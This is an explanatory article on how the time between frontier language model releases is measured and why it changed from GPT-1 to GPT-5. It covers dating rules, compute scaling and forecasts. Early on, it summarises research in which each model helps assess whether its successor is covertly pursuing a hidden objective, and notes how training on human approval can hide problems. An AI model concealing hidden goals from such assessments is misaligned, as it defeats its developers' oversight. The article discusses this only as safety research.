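# Release intervals between frontier language model generations, from GPT-2 to GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4

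## What counts as a generation and how an interval is measured

A frontier language model is an AI system, built to read and write text, at or near the highest general capability publicly known when its developer releases it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has released a numbered line of these models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-6 in 2026. Anthropic's line is called Claude, and Google's is called Gemini. The release interval is the time between the release of one model in a line and the release of the next. It can be weeks or years, depending on which models a person counts as separate and which day they treat as the release date.

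### Why anyone counts

The main reason for counting generations comes from AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Much of this work is trial and error. Researchers look for bad behaviour in a current model, change their methods, and see whether the change holds up in the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that powerful AI will arrive as a series of systems, and that the way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before it. If ten more models will appear before AI becomes too powerful for anyone to correct, researchers get about ten chances to test whether their fixes survive a rise in capability. An extra year without a new model gives them useful time with the old ones, but it doesn't give them another chance to run that test.

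The number of years between two models can be a poor measure of how much capability advanced between them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety work. They assume that capability won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort put into it, so researchers can test their methods step by step. They deliberately assume nothing about speed in calendar time, because AI systems that do AI research might compress many steps into a short period.

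*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) models AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N works with human researchers to align Agent N+1, and together they estimate the probability that the new agent is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that the capability gap between successive agents stays small enough for each to help align and assess the next. If fewer agents cover the same total rise in capability, the gaps between them are larger on average.

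The number of models still to come limits how often developers can find and learn from errors in earlier ones, but it doesn't determine how well they will do so. Bowkis and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to warn that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) makes the related complaint that training on human approval fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see, and nobody can iterate on a problem they can't see. OpenAI treats lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones.

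### How developers make and name models

Developers make a language model in two phases. In pretraining, which is long and expensive, a neural network learns from an enormous collection of examples to predict text and other data. The resulting base model can continue a document plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model afterwards, including training it on feedback from humans or AI, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. A developer can put one base model through post-training several times and release each result as a new model.

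A reasoning model comes out of that later phase, trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of working before it answers. *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes the technique as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. The technique matters for counting generations because it can produce a big gain in ability without a new base model.

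Developers also sell models in several tiers at once. A tier is a size and price class within one developer's range. For example, Anthropic's Opus is a tier above its Sonnet, and Google's Pro is a tier above its Flash. A table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, dates GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano to 7 August 2025. Counting all three as successive models would add two intervals of zero days.

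Point releases carry fractional version numbers, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Developers don't have to match the change in the number to the change in the model, or change the number at all. Anthropic released one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a better one under the same name that October. OpenAI also released GPT-4 in dated versions, and in Epoch AI's 2025 scores the June 2023 version ranks slightly below the March original.

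### Four units

The simplest unit to count is the whole-number generation, which begins when a model's name moves to a new whole number, as from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Anyone can check this count without knowing how the developer built the model. Its weakness is that it depends on naming decisions. For example, it excludes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, regardless of their capability, because they aren't part of the GPT numbering.

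Counting new base models follows the engineering more closely. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and admits that their results sometimes surprise the people running them. Someone counting tests would want to capture such experiments. But developers often don't disclose which models share a base. Epoch AI's model database has a field for the base model each later model was built from, and it is filled in for 709 of 3,731 entries. Some of the blanks are models to which the field doesn't apply, so the number of blanks doesn't show how often developers withhold this information. Even a perfect count of base models would miss gains that came from post-training alone.

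A person could instead define a generation as a fixed step on some scale of capability, ignoring names and training methods, and record the date each time the best available model climbs another step. This definition best fits the argument about Agent N and Agent N+1, because the size of the gap determines whether old lessons carry over. It requires a trustworthy scale and a choice of step size. Halving the step would double the number of generations counted for the same models.

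The flagship release, the broadest of the four units, is any whole-number or point release that becomes a developer's leading general model or the leading model of its top tiers. It includes GPT-5.4 but excludes GPT-5 nano. Using this unit gives much higher counts than using whole numbers, and a modest update counts the same as a major advance. Iacono (2026) faced the same difficulty in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, which audited 40 studies of AI models to see how out of date the tested models were. Iacono distinguishes calendar distance, measured in days, from generational distance, which depends on both the number and the scale of later releases. Two models that are both 200 days old may have been followed by very different numbers of releases. The audit measured calendar distance but did not code generational distance.

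Small updates have some value as tests. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should reduce how far lessons from one model must generalize to apply to the next, and a run of small releases does that. But a point release a few weeks after its predecessor mostly shows whether the latest fix worked, and gives weak evidence about a model far more capable than either. The number of chances to learn therefore probably lies between the count of whole-number versions and the higher count of all flagship releases.

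The definition of "frontier" can also change the count. Epoch AI's database defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, rather than by what it can do. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* required a model to rank in the top ten by this measure when it was released, while Epoch AI's documentation elsewhere requires the top five.

### A scale for capability

For steps of capability the most useful scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Single benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers and researchers score models, wear out quickly: within one to three years the best models score near full marks, and the test can no longer separate them. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fits all the scores together with this formula:

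$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b])$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 0.1, a model ten points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%, and one twenty points above it about 88%.

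The fit can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, because many other models have been run on overlapping sets of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, states that the fit assumes nothing about how capability grows over time or with computing power. This is an advantage here because a scale that assumed steady progress could not be used to find out whether progress had sped up.

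The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. In principle, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. A release is a capability record if it scores above every earlier model.

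A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score on the index. Scores shift a little as new data are added, so a model that sets a record by a small margin may later lose it. Developers can also make their models look better than they are by training towards particular benchmarks. A commenter on Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, pointed out that the index excludes models from before 2023, so it can't measure the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

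### Which day is the release date

An interval is the number of days between two models' release dates. At least four dates might count as a model's release: the end of training, the announcement, the start of limited access, and general availability.

The date when training ends matters most to a developer's own safety staff, who can study a model long before customers see it, but developers seldom publish that date. A model's identifier sometimes contains a date earlier than its release. The identifier for Claude Opus 4, for example, contains the date 14 May 2025, while Epoch AI's table lists the model's release date as 22 May.

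OpenAI's o1 shows how the later dates can spread out. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, and the full model reached ChatGPT on 5 December. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024) reported that Plus and Team subscribers got it first, with business and education customers due to follow a week later. On 17 December OpenAI began offering o1 through its API, which lets outside programmers build on a model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available* (2024) reported that API access was limited to developers in the top usage tier, which required spending at least $1,000 a month. Epoch AI's table dates o1 to 17 December because it lists the API version, which OpenAI (2024) described as a new post-trained version of the model already in ChatGPT.

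The interval from o1-preview to o1 is 84 days by the ChatGPT release date and 96 days by the API release date. That 12-day difference would be negligible in the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it is significant when models arrive every month or two.

Announcement dates can distort an interval by much more. OpenAI previewed o3 at the end of the same run of December launches and invited safety researchers to apply for early access, but it didn't release the model until 16 April 2025. The interval between o1 and o3 is 15 days if measured between announcements, but 132 days if measured from o1's arrival in ChatGPT to o3's release.

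For most purposes, the best release date to use is the first day ordinary customers could use the model, even if some groups had to wait a little longer. Developers publish that date, and outside researchers can start testing then. For o1 it is 5 December. Later interruptions don't change the date, so Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026, went offline and returned on 1 July, keeps its June date. Databases are a good starting point but need checking against developers' own pages. Epoch AI's database, for example, has a single date field for publication, announcement or release, and gives the 15th of the month when the day is unknown.

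### Averages, and what happens when labs are pooled

If Lab A releases a model on days 0, 60, 120 and 180, and Lab B does so on days 30, 90, 150 and 210, each lab has four releases and three intervals of 60 days. The mean interval (the total time divided by the number of intervals) and the median (the middle value when the intervals are ordered by length) are both 60 days for each lab.

If Lab A then takes 300 days to release its fifth model, its intervals are 60, 60, 60 and 300 days. Its mean doubles to 120 days, while its median stays at 60. The median better describes the usual wait, but the mean is better for estimating how many models fit into a long span because it accounts for the full length of every gap.

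The pooled interval is the average gap between releases when all labs are put into one sequence. In the original example of eight releases from two labs, a model appears on day 0, day 30, day 60 and so on, so the pooled interval is 30 days. That is half of each lab's own interval, though neither lab has sped up. A third lab on the same 60-day schedule would lower the long-run average to 20 days. A falling pooled interval can therefore mean that labs are releasing faster, or only that there are more labs in the pool.

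Whether 30 or 60 days is the right interval depends on who is learning. A researcher outside both labs who can test every model on the market gets a new one every 30 days on average, while Lab A's staff get a successor to their own model every 60. If Lab B's model is about as capable as the one Lab A released a month earlier, it gives the researcher a useful second example of that level of capability, but it doesn't give anyone a more capable model to study.

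## GPT-2 to GPT-4: intervals that grew with each model

OpenAI published its first GPT model on 11 June 2018 and announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, 248 days later. GPT-3 followed on 28 May 2020, after 469 days, and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after another 1,020 days. If only whole-numbered versions are counted and intervals are measured between announcements, each interval was about twice as long as the one before. But there are only three intervals, and some reasonable alternative dates break the pattern.

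### What changed with each number

| Model | Announced | Days since previous | Parameters | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – | about 100 million | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 | 1.5 billion | not given in the announcement |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 | 175 billion | 3,640 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 | withheld (press estimate: 1 trillion) | withheld |

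Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in one day at a million billion operations per second.

GPT-1 showed that one pretrained network could serve many purposes. OpenAI pretrained it on a few thousand books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task by training it a little further on labelled examples. Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. In its post on the model, OpenAI saw "significant room for improvement" from simply using more compute and data.

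OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of the first GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The scale-up allowed GPT-2 to attempt translation, summarisation and question answering without fine-tuning, although it scored far below specialised systems on those tasks.

GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it could pick up a task from a handful of worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the network. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86% with several, up from GPT-2's 63%.

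Brown and colleagues also showed how they worked out the training compute. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in training, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters triples the total, which gives six operations per parameter per token:

$$C = 6 \times N \times D = 6 \times (174.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{23}$$

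Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The result is about 3,800 times the compute used to train GPT-1.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for GPT-4, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. *GPT-4*, a page of unofficial estimates on the website LifeArchitect, repeats a news report of 1 trillion parameters. It also lists the model as a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. If the design is listed correctly, the growth in compute since GPT-3 is hard to judge from the parameter count, because GPT-3 used all of its parameters for every token.

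The case for calling GPT-4 a new generation therefore rests on its capabilities. It accepted images as well as text. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the top 10% of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 86% to GPT-3.5's 70%. The gap looked smaller in ordinary use. When OpenAI had people compare the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts, they preferred GPT-4's answer 70% of the time. These comparisons are all with GPT-3.5, so they measure only part of the improvement over GPT-3.

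### How far the choice of date moves the intervals

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, which was about the size of GPT-1, because it worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. A medium version followed in May, and one with 774 million parameters in August. The full model came out on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that day.

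OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study each size before the next one arrived. In its August update, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and noted that the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. The stages were an early attempt to learn from one release before making the next, but they all fell within one generation, so a count of whole-numbered versions includes only the February release.

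Dating GPT-2 from November cuts the interval to GPT-3 from 469 days to 205. However, the shorter interval dates the two models by different rules, since it runs from the day people could download GPT-2 to the day they could read a paper about GPT-3. OpenAI began taking requests for access to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 and opened its API to everyone on 18 November 2021, when it judged its safeguards good enough. Reference works also disagree on the date, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates GPT-3 to July 2020.

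Applying one rule at a time gives these intervals, in days:

| Dating rule | GPT-1 to GPT-2 | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement or paper | 248 | 469 | 1,020 |
| Full model on public offer, including by application | 512 | 219 | 1,006 |
| Full model available without special approval | 512 | 744 | 481 |

Only the first row rises steadily. In the third row, the wait for GPT-4 is the shortest of the three.

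The announcement dates are still the best guide to how long OpenAI took to build each model, because the extra delays in the other rows came mostly from caution about access. For an outside researcher who wanted to test the models, the intervals would have been closer to those in the second or third row. Dating a model from the first day ordinary customers could use it works well for recent models. Here that method gives the third row, since customers had to apply for access to GPT-3 for its first 17 months.

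OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before announcing it. The LifeArchitect page dates the end of training to August 2022 and quotes OpenAI as saying it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. "Training" here presumably means pretraining, since post-training continued. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, mentions six months of aligning the model. Microsoft was already running an early version in its Bing chatbot in February 2023.

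The interval from GPT-3's paper to the end of GPT-4's training is roughly 800 days. That is about 200 days shorter than the usual figure, which runs to GPT-4's release, but still much longer than the 469 days between GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI found that the base model did as well, on average, as the post-trained one on multiple-choice exam questions, so much of the exam performance that impressed people in March 2023 had probably existed inside OpenAI since training ended the previous summer.

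### GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

Counting only whole-number versions leaves out several better models that OpenAI released between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. On 27 January 2022 the company made InstructGPT the default on its API. InstructGPT was GPT-3 with post-training on human feedback, which made it better at following instructions and less prone to inventing facts. More capable versions followed on 15 March. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot fine-tuned from one of these newer models, and began to call the series GPT-3.5.

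The GPT-3.5 label was partly retrospective, because API customers had been using some GPT-3.5 models since March. GPT-3.5 could therefore date from March or from ChatGPT's launch 260 days later. The later date splits the 1,020 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4 into 916 and 104, making the whole sequence 248, 469, 916 and 104 days. Counting InstructGPT as well splits the 916 days into 609 and 307. With or without InstructGPT, counting GPT-3.5 is enough to end the run of lengthening intervals.

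ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, which gave it a far larger public effect than GPT-3 had. Its underlying model was better, but that was probably not the main reason. Like other base models, GPT-3 only continues text, so someone who wanted a translation had to set up a pattern for it to complete, often with examples. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important change in GPT-3.5 was that people could tell the assistant what they wanted. That opened the models to people who knew nothing about prompt design. ChatGPT was also a website that anyone could use for free.

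OpenAI chose the version number before it knew how the public would respond, and version numbers don't reflect ease of use. Counting base models might not help either, because GPT-3.5 is thinly documented. Afridi and colleagues note that its documentation is scattered across alignment studies, product posts and model pages, with no main technical paper like those for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The argument that developers learn from each model before the next also applies to releases without a new whole number, such as ChatGPT. In its GPT-4 launch announcement, OpenAI credits lessons from ChatGPT with improving the model's alignment. Those lessons could change only GPT-4's post-training, because its pretraining had ended three months before ChatGPT launched.

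### Why large steps in scale took longer

It seems obvious that a much bigger model should take longer to make, but size alone doesn't explain why the intervals kept doubling. Suppose each generation needs $k$ times the compute of the last, and the compute available to the developer grows by a factor of $g$ every year. The interval in years is then

$$T = \frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

If every model needs 100 times as much compute as the one before and the supply of compute grows tenfold a year, each generation takes two years, however large the models become. The intervals lengthen only if that multiple rises or the supply grows more slowly.

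Growth in OpenAI's training compute almost certainly slowed after GPT-3. Compute rose 3,800-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 in 717 days, or about 66-fold a year. There is no official figure for GPT-4, but dogesator, a poster on an internet forum, estimated in 2024 that a full GPT generation meant about 100 times more raw compute. If that holds for GPT-4, compute grew about fivefold a year after GPT-3.

The early pace was possible because OpenAI started with only eight GPUs, which a company could multiply many times over with machines that already existed. Training GPT-3 on that same eight-GPU machine would have taken more than 300 years, and by then OpenAI needed computers that nobody had on hand. Bass (2023), in *The insanely powerful supercomputer Microsoft built for AI workloads*, reports that when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed to build it a supercomputer, Microsoft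 had nothing like what OpenAI needed and wasn't sure it could build something that big. When a training run needs a larger computer than any supplier owns, the interval between models has to include the time to build one.

The software had to change too. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a 2020 technical overview, notes that the largest language models were growing at least tenfold every year, much faster than the memory on a single GPU. GPT-3 needed several times more memory than the largest GPU had, so OpenAI had to split the network across many chips and coordinate them.

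Work on this scale also takes more people. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one workshop participant compared models like GPT-3 to particle accelerator experiments, because separate teams have to run the experiments, maintain the computing infrastructure, develop the algorithms and look for problems in the model. By dogesator's count, GPT-2 had 5 authors, GPT-3 had 31 and GPT-4 had about 180.

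Expensive runs leave less room for mistakes. While preparing GPT-3's training data, Brown and colleagues tried to remove passages that also appeared in the tests they planned to use. A bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much, so they had to estimate the damage afterwards. For GPT-4, OpenAI made predictability a central part of the project, because it couldn't afford to tune such a large model by trial and error. It trained small models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted this curve to their results:

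$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

$L$ is the model's final prediction error, $C$ is the training compute, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. Building the tools for this took work before the main run could begin, but a failed run would presumably have wasted more time than building them took.

The LifeArchitect page estimates that GPT-4's main training run went from May to August 2022. If so, about 24 of the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 passed before the run started, and about seven after it ended. Halving the length of the run would have shortened the interval only slightly.

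None of this means GPT-5 had to take longer than GPT-4. Available compute can grow faster again if suppliers start building data centres ahead of demand. A developer can also accept a smaller increase in scale or get more out of post-training.

### The 33-month forecast

In that 2024 forum thread, dogesator used past release gaps to predict that GPT-5 would arrive around December 2025. The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been about 33 months, and a second gap of the same length would end on 28 December 2025. Dogesator admitted that 33 months was a single data point and put more weight on other evidence, including the claim that the gap between full GPT generations had "never shrunk" since GPT-1.

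Dogesator also based the forecast on a remark by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, which dogesator took to mean that models with PhD-level ability in some areas were about a year and a half away. The forecast also fit Nvidia's expectation that it would not make its new B200 chips in large numbers until 2025. When another poster asked whether the forecast allowed for OpenAI's growing staff, dogesator replied that each generation had also needed far more people. If the number of authors kept growing about sixfold per generation, GPT-5 would need some 1,080, and dogesator had last heard that OpenAI employed around 800 people. Dogesator did not expect that shortfall to delay the model.

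Other posters thought competition would force OpenAI to move sooner. Anthropic had just released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one commenter thought it unreasonable to expect OpenAI to release nothing stronger than its current models for a year and a half. Dogesator agreed. The forecast of a long wait applied only to GPT-5, and Dogesator expected a GPT-4.5 within months, possibly followed by improved versions.

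Dogesator replied that chip deliveries and construction schedules largely fix GPT-5's release date in advance, so extra staff or better research would make the model stronger but not bring it out sooner. This is plausible for a developer that has already decided how much compute the next whole-number model requires. It is less convincing as a prediction about names, because OpenAI could call a model GPT-5 whenever it liked. Another commenter made a similar point about urgency and guessed that GPT-5 would appear in the first quarter of 2025 or earlier.

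The claim that gaps had never shrunk held only for announcement dates, and it rested on just three intervals, which in random order would run from shortest to longest one time in six. Under both of the other dating rules, at least one interval is shorter than the one before it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, so the gap has now shrunk by announcement date too.

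## GPT-4 to GPT-5: 29 months with many models in between

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 877 days (about 29 months) after GPT-4. In between, it released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. Including these models divides the period into five intervals, with a mean of 175 days and a median of 189. These figures exclude the reasoning models o1 and o3, which OpenAI numbered separately.

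| Model | Released | Days since previous | Price per million tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | $37.50 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 237 | $15.00 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 | $7.50 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 290 | $93.75 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (probably too low) |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 46 | $3.50 | no figure |
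| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 115 | $3.44 | no figure |

The prices are launch prices for a mix of three parts input to one part output. The compute figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which calculated GPT-4's from the hardware and the length of the training run but inferred the next three from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are within a factor of two of each other, which is too close to tell whether OpenAI scaled up in the first 14 months after GPT-4.

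### What each release changed

GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper than GPT-4 and could read 128,000 tokens at once, compared with about 33,000 for the largest version of GPT-4. Afridi and colleagues expect people to remember it more as an optimisation than a conceptual leap. Its release date is debatable because OpenAI offered a preview in November 2023 and a substantial update on 9 April 2024. Dating the model from the update would lengthen the first interval from 237 to 392 days and shorten the second from 189 to 34.

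OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network on text, images and audio, so a person could talk to it and hear a reply almost as quickly as in a human conversation. It cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a model for programmers, through its API. It could take in about a million tokens and was better at coding and following instructions. Despite its lower number, it came out 46 days after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI judged that it performed better than that model.

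GPT-5 is hard to describe as one model because it combines a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router. The router sends each request to one of the two models, depending on how hard the request looks and what the user asks for. OpenAI's *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025) presents GPT-5 as uniting and exceeding GPT-4o and the o-series of reasoning models.

### GPT-4.5 and the name GPT-5

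GPT-4.5 stands out in the table because it cost more than twelve times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI has confirmed part of its history. On 28 May 2024, the company announced that it had recently begun training its "next frontier model". On 12 February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would next ship GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion. Axios' *AI+* (2025) reported that the company also called it "our last non-chain-of-thought model".

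OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes the model as the company's largest yet and a step forward in scaling pretraining. OpenAI released it as a research preview, warned that it was "not a replacement for GPT-4o", and said it might not keep offering the model to outside developers. It did not say it had ever meant to call the model GPT-5.

In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 project was code-named Orion and that Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. According to the Journal's sources, a test run in mid-2023 went slowly and suggested that a full-sized run would take far too long. OpenAI started a large run in May 2024, then found that its training data were less varied than it had thought. It had spent too much to start again, so researchers looked for more data while the run continued. The sources said that Orion was better than OpenAI's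 existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

The reported start in May fits OpenAI's own announcement. Epoch AI also estimates that the run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and it considers GPT-4.5 a likely attempt at a model called GPT-5. The newsletter Understanding AI argued in February 2025 that people could think of GPT-4.5 as the model everyone had expected to be called GPT-5. That argument concerns outsiders' expectations, so it adds little evidence about OpenAI's plans.

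The number 4.5 fits the old naming convention. Earlier whole-number generations had each used roughly 100 times more training compute than the last, so half a generation on the same multiplicative scale is a factor of ten. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the team was aiming for "another 10x jump". The Journal's account could still be true, since OpenAI may have hoped that a tenfold increase would produce a model good enough to call GPT-5. Altman said in September 2024 that the company had also considered giving that name to o1.

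### A bigger model, then a smaller one

Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate gives GPT-4.5 only about three times GPT-4's compute. The evidence about hardware points higher. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Training compute is then

$$C = n \times t \times p \times u$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $t$ is the time in seconds, $p$ is each chip's peak speed and $u$ is the share of that speed the run achieves. If $p$ is $10^{15}$ operations per second and $u$ is 35%, which is a typical value, the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges give about $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations and the high ends about $5 \times 10^{26}$. That is 5 to 24 times GPT-4's compute, so a tenfold increase is plausible.

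The run was also too big for any one computer cluster available to OpenAI. Tootoonchian said the company had to train across several clusters and change much of its software to do so. OpenAI had faced a similar shortage of large enough machines before GPT-3.

If GPT-5 had followed the earlier trend, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI has not given a figure for GPT-5's compute, but its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less than it had for GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less than its immediate predecessor.

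According to Epoch AI, developers typically spent 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training until about September 2024. The techniques behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one that took $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

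OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute for experiments at that size. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

This comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments.

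### Had progress stalled?

Many people took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had slowed. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found it slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others, and a far smaller advance than GPT-3 or GPT-4 had been. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), in the newsletter Puck, described the releases since GPT-4 as incremental updates that OpenAI had apparently not thought worthy of the name GPT-5. In February 2025, when Altman described the plans for GPT-5, one forum commenter suspected OpenAI of attaching the name to a bundle of existing technology to create an illusion of rapid progress.

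Others thought the progress was real but spread across many releases. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argued that frequent releases made each step smaller, but that many small steps still added up to a large change. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) also attributed the disappointment to more frequent releases.

GPT-4.5 is the best evidence for a stall. When it launched, Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that pretraining had begun to give diminishing returns. OpenAI's own figures show that the extra pretraining did help, but that a small reasoning model did better on most of the tests of science, mathematics and coding:

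| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 was far better at recalling facts, as one would expect of a model trained on more text, but the gain in ordinary use was modest. Testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type, compared with 70% for GPT-4 against GPT-3.5.

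Whether this counts as a failure of scaling depends on what people expected from ten times the compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining, using Meta's Llama 3 models, which vary widely in size but came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 did about as well as that trend predicted, or better. Pretraining still worked, but reasoning techniques had become a much cheaper way to get the same improvement. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and had seen this as a disaster.

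The most direct test of the full step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a comparison by Epoch AI. It measured how many percentage points GPT-4 gained over GPT-3, and GPT-5 over GPT-4, on benchmarks that were prominent in each period and that the older model had struggled with. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements at both steps. But choosing tests that the older model did badly on makes a large gain likely, and Epoch AI itself calls the method naive. It also couldn't find the original GPT-4's scores on three of the benchmarks, so it used scores from later versions of GPT-4, which probably makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

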